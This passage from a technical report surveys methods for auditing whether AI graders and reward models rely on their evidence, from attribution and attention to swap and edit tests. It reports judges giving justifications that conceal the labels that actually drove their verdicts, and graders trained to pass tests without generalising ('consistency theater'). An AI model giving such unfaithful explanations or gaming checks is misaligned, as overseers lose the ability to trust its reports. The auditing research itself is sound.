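In the example, this gives each passage one half in both cases, as Shapley values do. Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps and a black image as the reference. A black reference can produce a false zero. If the numbers on the bicycle chart are black, they match the reference and get no credit, even if the grader relies on them completely.

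| Method | Either passage is enough | Both are needed | Grader uses neither | Runs for 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 21 |
| Shapley values, exact | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Linear model | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | 32 or more |
| Gradients | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, forwards and backwards |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | About 25, forwards and backwards |

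In Hooker and colleagues' test, plain and integrated gradients were among the methods that did no better than chance. Two methods that combined many noisy gradient estimates did much better, but other ways of combining them did not help.

### Attention weights

Language models process text with *attention heads*, components that calculate weights for how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. The model already produces these weights when it runs, so using them takes almost no extra computation, and a plot of them can look like a record of what the grader read.

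But attention to a passage doesn't show that the verdict depends on it, because later steps may discard the information. A grader could give the same attention to both passages of the shop's report whether its verdict depended on one, both or neither. An auditor who relied on attention alone might conclude that a blind grader had used its evidence.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) recounts a 2019 debate over whether attention weights show which parts of the input matter to a model's output. Jain and Wallace found that the weights didn't correlate well with other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights a lot without substantially changing the output. Serrano and Smith found that the weights did predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted it better.

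Later results depend on the model. In the ContextCite experiments, averaging attention weights over all heads worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini. An auditor therefore can't know in advance how well averaging will work for a new grader.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that attention becomes more useful once deletion tests show which heads to trust. In one example, a model read an account of a football game and stated the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to the lengths of his three field goals, while others attended to unrelated words. They learned a weight for each head from 2,000 training examples with 32 random deletions each, or about 64,000 runs. After that, attributing a new output took less than half the time of a single run, and the results were about as good as those from fitting a new linear model with many deletions.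 The models had at most 8 billion parameters and were answering questions or summarizing, so an auditor would need to repeat the training and check the results for each grader.

### Reasons that the grader gives

The easiest method is to ask the grader for its reasons or for the passages it relied on. However, a model can write a plausible justification after reaching a verdict for some other reason. If the grader accepts the claim about May from stored knowledge and then cites a matching passage, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the passage led to the verdict. The auditor can test for this by deleting the cited sentences and checking whether the verdict changes.

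*ERASER* (2019) collected datasets in which people had marked the snippets that supported each answer. These annotations can show whether a model cites sensible evidence, but a model may cite the same snippet as a person without having used it.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant labels change judges' verdicts and explanations. Five open-weight judges made 1,000 comparisons apiece, each between two summaries of the same document. In the main experiments, one language model wrote both summaries, and their content was nearly the same. Two people each reviewed 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

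The texts stayed the same across five conditions:

- no labels
- labels saying that a language model wrote the first summary and traditional software wrote the second
- the same labels swapped
- official-looking badges with no information
- swapped labels, which the researchers corrected after the first verdict

They also compared three prompts. The first asked for a direct verdict with a short explanation, and the second asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, *Proof-Before-Preference*, told the judge to take notes with quotations, then score the summaries using only those notes. The table shows how often each judge preferred the first summary, which carried the "language model" label in the labeled runs.

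| Judge | Direct verdict: no labels | With labels | Criteria first: no labels | With labels | Notes first: no labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 10% | 68% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 11% | 66% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 21% | 92% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 17% | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 14% | 81% | 5% | 5% |

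With the first two prompts, the labels had a large effect, and so did badges. When giving a direct verdict, four judges preferred the first summary 68% to 100% of the time, while Qwen preferred it 23% of the time.

The results for swapped labels are hard to interpret. According to the main text, the judges barely moved towards the summary that the swapped labels favored, but part of the appendix says they followed the misleading labels. The counts show that they still preferred the first summary 75% to 100% of the time, whereas a judge that simply followed the label should have switched to the second.

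When the researchers corrected the labels, 76% to 85% of the direct verdicts changed, compared with 5% to 22% when notes came first. Some judges may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again, and the researchers don't report a control for this.

The evidence about the explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues report that when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation still changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, 0.5 means two explanations are unrelated in meaning and 1 means they are opposites, so these figures are implausibly high for two explanations of the same verdict. They also measured how often an explanation was closer to a description of the favored label than to one of the other label. Even the highest rate, about 0.43 for Mistral, is below one half. Without the same measurement on unlabeled runs, these rates don't show that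 the labels shaped the explanations.

Proof-Before-Preference made the judges much steadier, mainly because they declared ties in 82% to 94% of the unlabeled comparisons. People declared ties at a similar rate, so the judges were probably right to do so for these pairs. But labels would also have no effect on a judge that always declares a tie. A stronger test would apply the same prompt and labels to pairs in which one summary is clearly better.

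*The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) checked whether judges' explanations mention the labels. The judges favored answers labeled as written by a human or dated 2025 over ones labeled as written by an unknown source or dated 1950. Their justifications didn't give the labels as a reason, so an auditor who read only the justifications would have thought the verdicts were based on the content of the answers.

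The hidden cause can also be in the instructions. *Context Over Content* reports that three judges became more lenient when a sentence in the instructions described what low scores would mean for the model being graded. Attribution that covers only the evidence would miss this cause.

### How researchers have applied attribution to graders

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to use attribution to audit a grader's use of evidence. Work on reward models has mostly used attribution for training. SCAR uses Shapley values to divide the reward for a whole response among its phrases. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses gradients to divide the reward for each reasoning step among its tokens. The method keeps the step's original reward as a baseline, which limits the effect of wrong attributions.

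These methods show which words in a response contributed to its reward. An auditor could apply the same calculations to an answer key or source document, but would still need to check the results by deleting or editing the passages they identify.

Accurate attributions can also be uninformative. In *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) gave a small judge five summaries of a news article and asked it to find the one by a particular model. It was right 6.2% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, because it usually picked the most fluent summary. Showing it which sentences had influenced the model's summaries didn't help, and showing it which phrases had done so lowered its accuracy to between 4.2% and 4.5%. One reason the attributions didn't help was that all the summaries drew on the same opening sentences. Similarly, two graders may rely on the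 same passage but interpret it differently.

### Measurements inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's weights can also look for signs of evidence use in its internal activity. Deng and colleagues, who developed the test that deletes cited sentences, made two such measurements.

The researchers first compared which neurons were active when a model checked claims against evidence and when it relied on general knowledge alone. For each condition, they selected the most active neurons that together accounted for 90% of the total activity. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. The researchers interpret the neurons outside the overlap as a sign that stored knowledge may compete with the evidence.

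The figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the overlap between two batches of claims checked in the same way. The two prompts also differed in their instructions and length, which could account for some of the difference. A neuron can also be active without affecting the verdict.

Second, they measured whether deleting evidence moved the model's internal state towards its state with no evidence. They recorded the state just before the model answered, and compared the direction of the change caused by each deletion with the direction of the change caused by removing all the evidence. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

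For the original Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose on three of the four datasets as the deletions continued. On the scientific claims, it rose from 0.427 to 0.456, but stayed at about 0.430 for the model trained to abstain when evidence is missing. On the climate claims, the two models' results overlapped.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the original model falls back on stored knowledge. But removing evidence makes the input more like the no-evidence input, so even a grader that had used its evidence properly should drift somewhat. The rise on the scientific claims is also small, equivalent to a drop from about 65 to 63 degrees in the angle between the two directions.

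Changing the internal state provides stronger evidence, because it shows whether the verdict depends on that state. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, did this with Themis and Prometheus, two small models trained as judges. They planted a single error in a news summary, such as a wrong name, and had the judge rate it. They then copied part of the internal state from the judge's run on the correct summary and measured how much of the original rating returned:

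effect = (rating after copying – rating with the error) / (rating without the error – rating with the error)

If the rating is 4 without the error, 2 with it and 3 after copying, the effect is 0.5. The study found that both judges registered the error in the early layers, at the changed word. By about the middle of the network, information about the error had reached the position where the judge produces its rating, and the rating formed in layer 25 or 26 of 32.

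The study included only cases in which the error changed the rating, so it shows how the judges react to errors they detect, not how often they detect them. The researchers edited the response, not the article. To test whether a judge uses the evidence, an auditor could edit the article instead, then run the judge on the edited version and replace its internal state at the edited words with the state from the original run.

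Deleting an internal component can mislead in the same way as deleting one of two redundant passages. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), researchers suppressed a neuron that supported a model's true-or-false verdicts, and other neurons that had been inactive or had opposed the verdict began to support it. The contribution of one of these neurons went from –2.86 to +2.93 as the suppression grew stronger. An auditor who suppressed only the first neuron and saw no change in the verdict could wrongly conclude that it had played no part.

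## Choosing a test, and reading results that disagree

A grader can pass one test and fail another because the tests measure different things. The first table lists the question each test is meant to answer and the results a blind grader and an ideal grader would get.

| Test | Question | Blind grader | Ideal grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without the evidence | Does the evidence make verdicts more accurate? | No gain | Gains everything the blind score leaves |
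| Removing the evidence | Does the verdict change when the evidence is missing? | No change beyond noise | Depends on the rule for missing evidence |
| Swapping in unrelated evidence | Does a mismatch change the verdict? | No change beyond noise | Stops accepting the response |
| Swapping the answer key | Does the grader follow the key or its own knowledge? | 100% right with the original key, 0% with the swapped one, if it knows the answers | 100% right with both |
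| Truth-flipping edit, minus a control | Does the verdict follow the evidence? | 0 | 1 |
| Detection rate | Can the grader catch an error using ordinary evidence? | At most 50%, if the wording gives nothing away | 100% |
| Deleting cited passages | Does the verdict depend on what the grader cites? | Keeps every verdict | Withdraws the verdict once no support remains |
| Exchanging the question (reward models) | Does the preference depend on the question? | Same preference | Preference reverses when it should |
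| Changing the explanation | Does text beside the answer sway the verdict? | Can pass or fail | Still tells right answers from wrong ones |
| Attribution | Which parts of the input produced the verdict? | No credit to the evidence | Credit to the parts that settle the case |

The second table shows how each test can mislead, what it needs, and how many times the grader has to run per case.

| Test | How it misleads | Needs | Runs |
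|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without the evidence | Too low, because gains and losses cancel | Correct verdicts | 2 |
| Removing the evidence | Too high if the grader reacts to the gap, too low if it knows the answer | Only the cases | 3, with a re-run |
| Swapping in unrelated evidence | Too low on responses the grader already rejected | Only the cases | 3, with a re-run |
| Swapping the answer key | Too favorable if the facts are obscure | Swapped keys and matching answers | 4 |
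| Truth-flipping edit, minus a control | Too low if the grader misses the edit | Editable evidence, people to check it | 3 |
| Detection rate | Too high if wording or stored knowledge reveals the error | A planted error | 4, half without evidence |
| Deleting cited passages | Too low if the evidence repeats itself | Numbered passages | 5, for four deletions |
| Exchanging the question | Wrong either way if based on raw scores | Two questions, two responses | 4 |
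| Changing the explanation | A pass doesn't show use of the evidence | Right and wrong answers with explanations | 3, with an empty explanation |
| Attribution | Can miss repeated facts | Many runs, or the model's weights | 32 or more |

Making the edits is often more demanding than running the grader. Khanbayov and Kurban made 26,712 grader calls for their main audit, but they had to drop a dataset because of the editing.

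The tables don't include asking the grader for its reasons, because stated reasons show little until someone changes the material they cite. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) did this with models that decide legal cases, replacing the statute or precedent the model had named with an unrelated one and keeping the facts the same. It concluded that naming an authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on that authority.

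### A short audit and a thorough one

An auditor with little time can learn the most from the detection rate:

1. Collect 100 cases. For each, write a correct response and a copy with one error that only the evidence reveals.
2. Grade both responses with the evidence and without it.
3. Compare the two detection rates. If they are 70% and 50%, the 95% margin on the difference is about 13 points, so the grader is very probably using the evidence.
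4. If the rates are about equal, check that the evidence reached the grader before concluding anything else.

This test takes 400 runs and no editing. It shows whether the grader uses its evidence at all, but not how often its verdict would follow a change in the evidence.

A thorough audit adds these steps:

1. Write down the expected verdicts, the rule for missing evidence and the smallest effect that would matter.
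2. Run the identical input twice, then a harmless control.
3. Run truth-flipping edits that people have checked.
4. Ask the grader directly what the edited evidence shows.
5. Repeat the edits with the explanation removed from the response.
6. Test a kind of change that the grader's developers did not use in training.
7. Use attribution on verdicts that remain unexplained.

Plain justifications are enough to test whether explanations sway the grader. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers no more than plain justifications did.

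### A blank image and an unrelated one

Khanbayov and Kurban ran several tests on the same nine judges. These are averages over their four datasets, with the first two columns giving the share of verdicts that changed:

| Judge | Blank image | Unrelated image | Grounding score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
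| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.04 | 0.08 | –0.01 | 0.48 |

On average, the four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when given a blank image and 57% when given an unrelated one. The four general-purpose open-weight judges changed more verdicts for the unrelated image (41%) than for the blank one (24%). Claude accounts for much of the gap among the proprietary judges, and without it their averages are 73% for blank images and 65% for unrelated ones. GPT-4o, though proprietary, also changed more verdicts for the unrelated image.

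Khanbayov and Kurban interpret a strong reaction to a blank image and a weak one to a wrong image as a sign that the grader responds to the presence of an image, not its content. On ChartQA, for example, blanking the chart changed 95% of Claude's verdicts, while substituting an image from another case changed 35%. If Claude always gives the same verdict for a blank image, it gave the opposite verdict in 95% of cases with the right chart and in at least 60% with the wrong one. Many of its verdicts would then have depended on whether it had an image, but hardly on which image it had.

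A grader can also be right to react weakly to an unrelated image. If a response is wrong, a grader that reads the chart will reject it with the original chart and should reject it again with an unrelated one. The auditor should therefore count changes separately for right and wrong responses.

Across the nine judges, the share of verdicts changed by a blank image correlated at only 0.54 with the grounding score. With so few judges, the 95% interval runs from about –0.2 to 0.9. For the unrelated image, the correlation was 0.85. Llama inflates both correlations because it hardly changed its verdicts in any test, and without it they fall to 0.24 and 0.71. This is weak evidence, but it favors the unrelated image if an auditor has time for only one of the two tests.

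The choice of test also affects which judge looks best. Claude ranks first for sensitivity to a blank image and eighth on the grounding score. Qwen2.5-VL ranks third on the grounding score and seventh on detection. Results also vary by task. GPT-4o's grounding score is 0.27 on charts and 0.95 on the small set of maps. Test cases should therefore resemble the evidence the grader will receive in use.

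### Four invented graders

Suppose an auditor tests four graders on 100 charts each. The responses normally include their working, but the last column shows results from repeating the edit test with only the answer ("June").

| Grader | Detection rate without the chart | With the chart | Verdicts changed by the edit | By the control | Reads the edited chart when asked | Bare answer: verdicts changed by the edit |
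|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 51% | 4% | 3% | 90% | 5% |
| B | 50% | 84% | 30% | 3% | 35% | 32% |
| C | 50% | 66% | 46% | 40% | 88% | 47% |
| D | 50% | 84% | 30% | 3% | 90% | 82% |

Grader A makes little or no use of the chart when it grades. The chart doesn't help it catch errors, and the edit changes hardly more verdicts than the control. A can read a chart when asked, so the auditor should check that the grading prompt includes the image. If the image is there, A is able to read charts but isn't using that ability when it grades.

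Grader B reads ordinary charts but misses most edits. Its grounding score is only 0.27, but its detection rate of 84% rules out a blind grader. When asked directly, it reads only 35% of the edited charts correctly, which is close to the share of verdicts that changed. Before rejecting B, the auditor should check the edits for faults such as faint bars or small labels.

Grader C is unstable. The edit changes nearly half of its verdicts, but so does a harmless control, which leaves a grounding score of 0.06. This score can understate how much C uses the chart, because noise also hides real changes. If every case is equally noisy, then

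grounding score = share of verdicts truly reversed × (1 – 2 × control flip rate)

For C, the share is therefore 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. However, the margin of error on the 0.06 is about 0.14 either way, so the true share could be anything from none to all. Taking the majority of five runs would lower the control flip rate from 40% to about 23%. Testing C also requires more cases, and its verdicts are not yet steady enough for anyone to rely on a single one.

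Grader D reads the chart but gives more weight to the text. Its first four scores are identical to B's, so the standard edit test can't distinguish the two. But D reads 90% of the edited charts correctly when asked, and it changes 82% of its verdicts when the response contains only an answer, with no working. The working must therefore be what keeps D from changing its verdict. Park and colleagues and *Cherry-pick Override* both describe real judges that behave this way.

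Better vision wouldn't help D. Removing the working might, but the auditor should also check whether D then rejects more right answers, since it may only have become stricter.

### Does passing predict better grading?

Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether judges with better scores were also better at choosing answers. Each of the eight judges scored several responses to the same question, and the response it scored highest counted as its choice. For ChartQA, some wrong responses gave a value for a bar that was 50% too low, 25% too high or 50% too high.

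On ChartQA, the judges chose a visually wrong response 11% (Claude) to 71% (Llama) of the time. A table in the same paper gives 8% for Claude and 55% for Llama, although it counts every wrong choice and so should show higher figures.

Neither test predicted how often the judges chose wrongly. The grounding score's rank correlation with wrong choices was 0.00 on ChartQA and –0.42 on ScienceQA. The detection rate's correlation was +0.60 on ChartQA and –0.66 on ScienceQA, so on ChartQA the judges that caught more planted errors tended to make more wrong choices. With eight judges, none of these correlations is distinguishable from chance.

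How the experiment counted ties may also have distorted the result. On MathVista, Llama gave every response the same score in all 16 cases, yet it is reported as choosing the correct response every time. Ties therefore seem to have counted as correct choices, so a blind grader that scored everything equally would get a perfect result. This would also explain how Claude chose so well on ChartQA, where it clearly preferred the correct response to the planted error in only 21% of cases. Counting a tie between *k* responses as 1/*k* of a correct choice would fix this.

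The null result therefore doesn't show that using the evidence is irrelevant to good grading, but nothing here shows that a higher grounding score leads to better choices either.

Accuracy on standard benchmarks can also fail to predict how well a grader chooses between answers. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained small reward models on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL. One learned from mistakes made by the models whose captions it would later choose between. Using it to select captions, instead of taking the model's default caption, reduced the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points. Yet it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while two reward models that didn't reduce such mistakes scored 66.9% and 68.2%. The measure of absent objects also supplied the training labels, so the gain may not extend to other errors. To find out whether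 a grader will choose well, an auditor should test it on the answers it will have to choose between.

### Training a grader on the test

A test becomes less informative once developers train graders on it. REAL, which taught a model to abstain when its evidence was missing, trained it on almost the same deletions that the test used. Two projects from 2026 train image judges in related ways, and Khanbayov and Kurban list these judges among those they haven't audited.

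In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge to describe the images, list the claims in each response, check those claims against its descriptions, compare the responses and then score them, in that order. The judge first trained on worked examples, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded the right format, the right choice and consistency. To test consistency, the researchers swapped the two responses, changed the labels in the judge's notes to match, and had it write a new comparison and new scores. The judge earned the reward if it still preferred the same response after the swap.

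The trained judge, MJ1, scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for the model it started from and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Before training with the consistency reward, the judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it chose them nearly equally often.

Swapping positions doesn't test whether a judge uses the evidence, because it doesn't change what the evidence supports. A blind judge that always prefers the longer response would pass every time. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could learn "consistency theater", meaning notes that agree with each other but not with the image.

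MJ1 tested blank and swapped images only on the untrained model. Accuracy fell close to chance with both, and consistency was lower with the wrong image than with a blank one. This suggests that the model used images before training, but it doesn't show that training made it use them more. MJ1's 80.2% on generated pictures is better evidence, because a judge that couldn't see the pictures would have little basis for choosing between them. But those pictures are the responses being graded. In the reasoning tasks, where an image can serve as evidence, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 76.4%, though some of that gain could come from the text.

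Park and colleagues trained a judge directly on planted visual errors. Each example had a correct response, a copy with a visual error, and a copy with both a visual error and faulty reasoning. The judge had to rank them in that order. It received a reward of 1 for the exact order, 2/3 or 1/3 for a partly correct order, and 0 for the reverse.

This training reduced both kinds of error in Flex-Judge. Errors it made despite reading the image correctly fell from 14.1% to 7.6% of comparisons, and its other errors fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. But the test used the same kind of planted error as the training, so the judge may have learned to recognize how such errors are written. Repeating the test without the images would help check this.

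The gain on ordinary comparisons was much smaller, and most of it didn't depend on the planted errors:

| Training of Flex-Judge | Agreement with people, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| No further training | 62.3% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 64.1% |
| Pairs with planted errors | 64.4% |
| Planted errors, with the ranking reward | 64.8% |

Li and colleagues give a clearer example of success on the training task that doesn't carry over. They trained one reward model to prefer a picture's own caption to another picture's. It was right on 99% of such pairs, but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%.

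Training on captions with altered details, such as a red fence changed to blue, worked better and raised the benchmark score to 67.3%. When the researchers altered more details per caption, accuracy on pairs of that kind rose from 82.0% to 99.6%, but the benchmark score rose only to 68.1%. The near-perfect score on the training task was a poor measure of the model's other abilities.

For this reason, an auditor should test a grader with a kind of change it didn't train on, not just new cases of a familiar kind. If the grader trained on planted errors in responses, the auditor can edit the image instead. If it trained on deleted passages, the auditor can replace a passage with one that says the opposite. If it trained on changes of color and number, the auditor can move an object. Developers may have trained on any published test, so the auditor should keep at least one kind of change private.

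### A minimum report

Khanbayov and Kurban recommend never reporting a grounding score without the detection rate. Readers also need to know how much results vary between re-runs and which exact model versions were tested. Khanbayov and Kurban ran each condition only once, so the variation in their audit is unknown, and they didn't record the exact versions of the open-weight models. Li and colleagues ask anyone who reports a reward model to state which pairs it trained on.

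A minimum report for grader B might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Grader | Exact version, date, settings and full prompt |
| Training | No known training on edited charts |
| Cases | 100 questions about 100 different charts |
| Rule for missing evidence | "Cannot tell" |
| Detection rate without and with the chart | 50% and 84% |
| Verdicts changed by the edit | 30 of 100 (28 in the right direction, 2 in the wrong one) |
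| Verdicts changed by the control and by a re-run | 3 and 2 of 100 |
| Edit minus control, with 95% interval | 27 points (17 to 37) |
| Check of the edits | People reviewed 50 and found no failures |
| Held-out kind of change | Two bars' labels exchanged: 26 of 100 verdicts changed |
| Data | Every score and verdict, one line per run |
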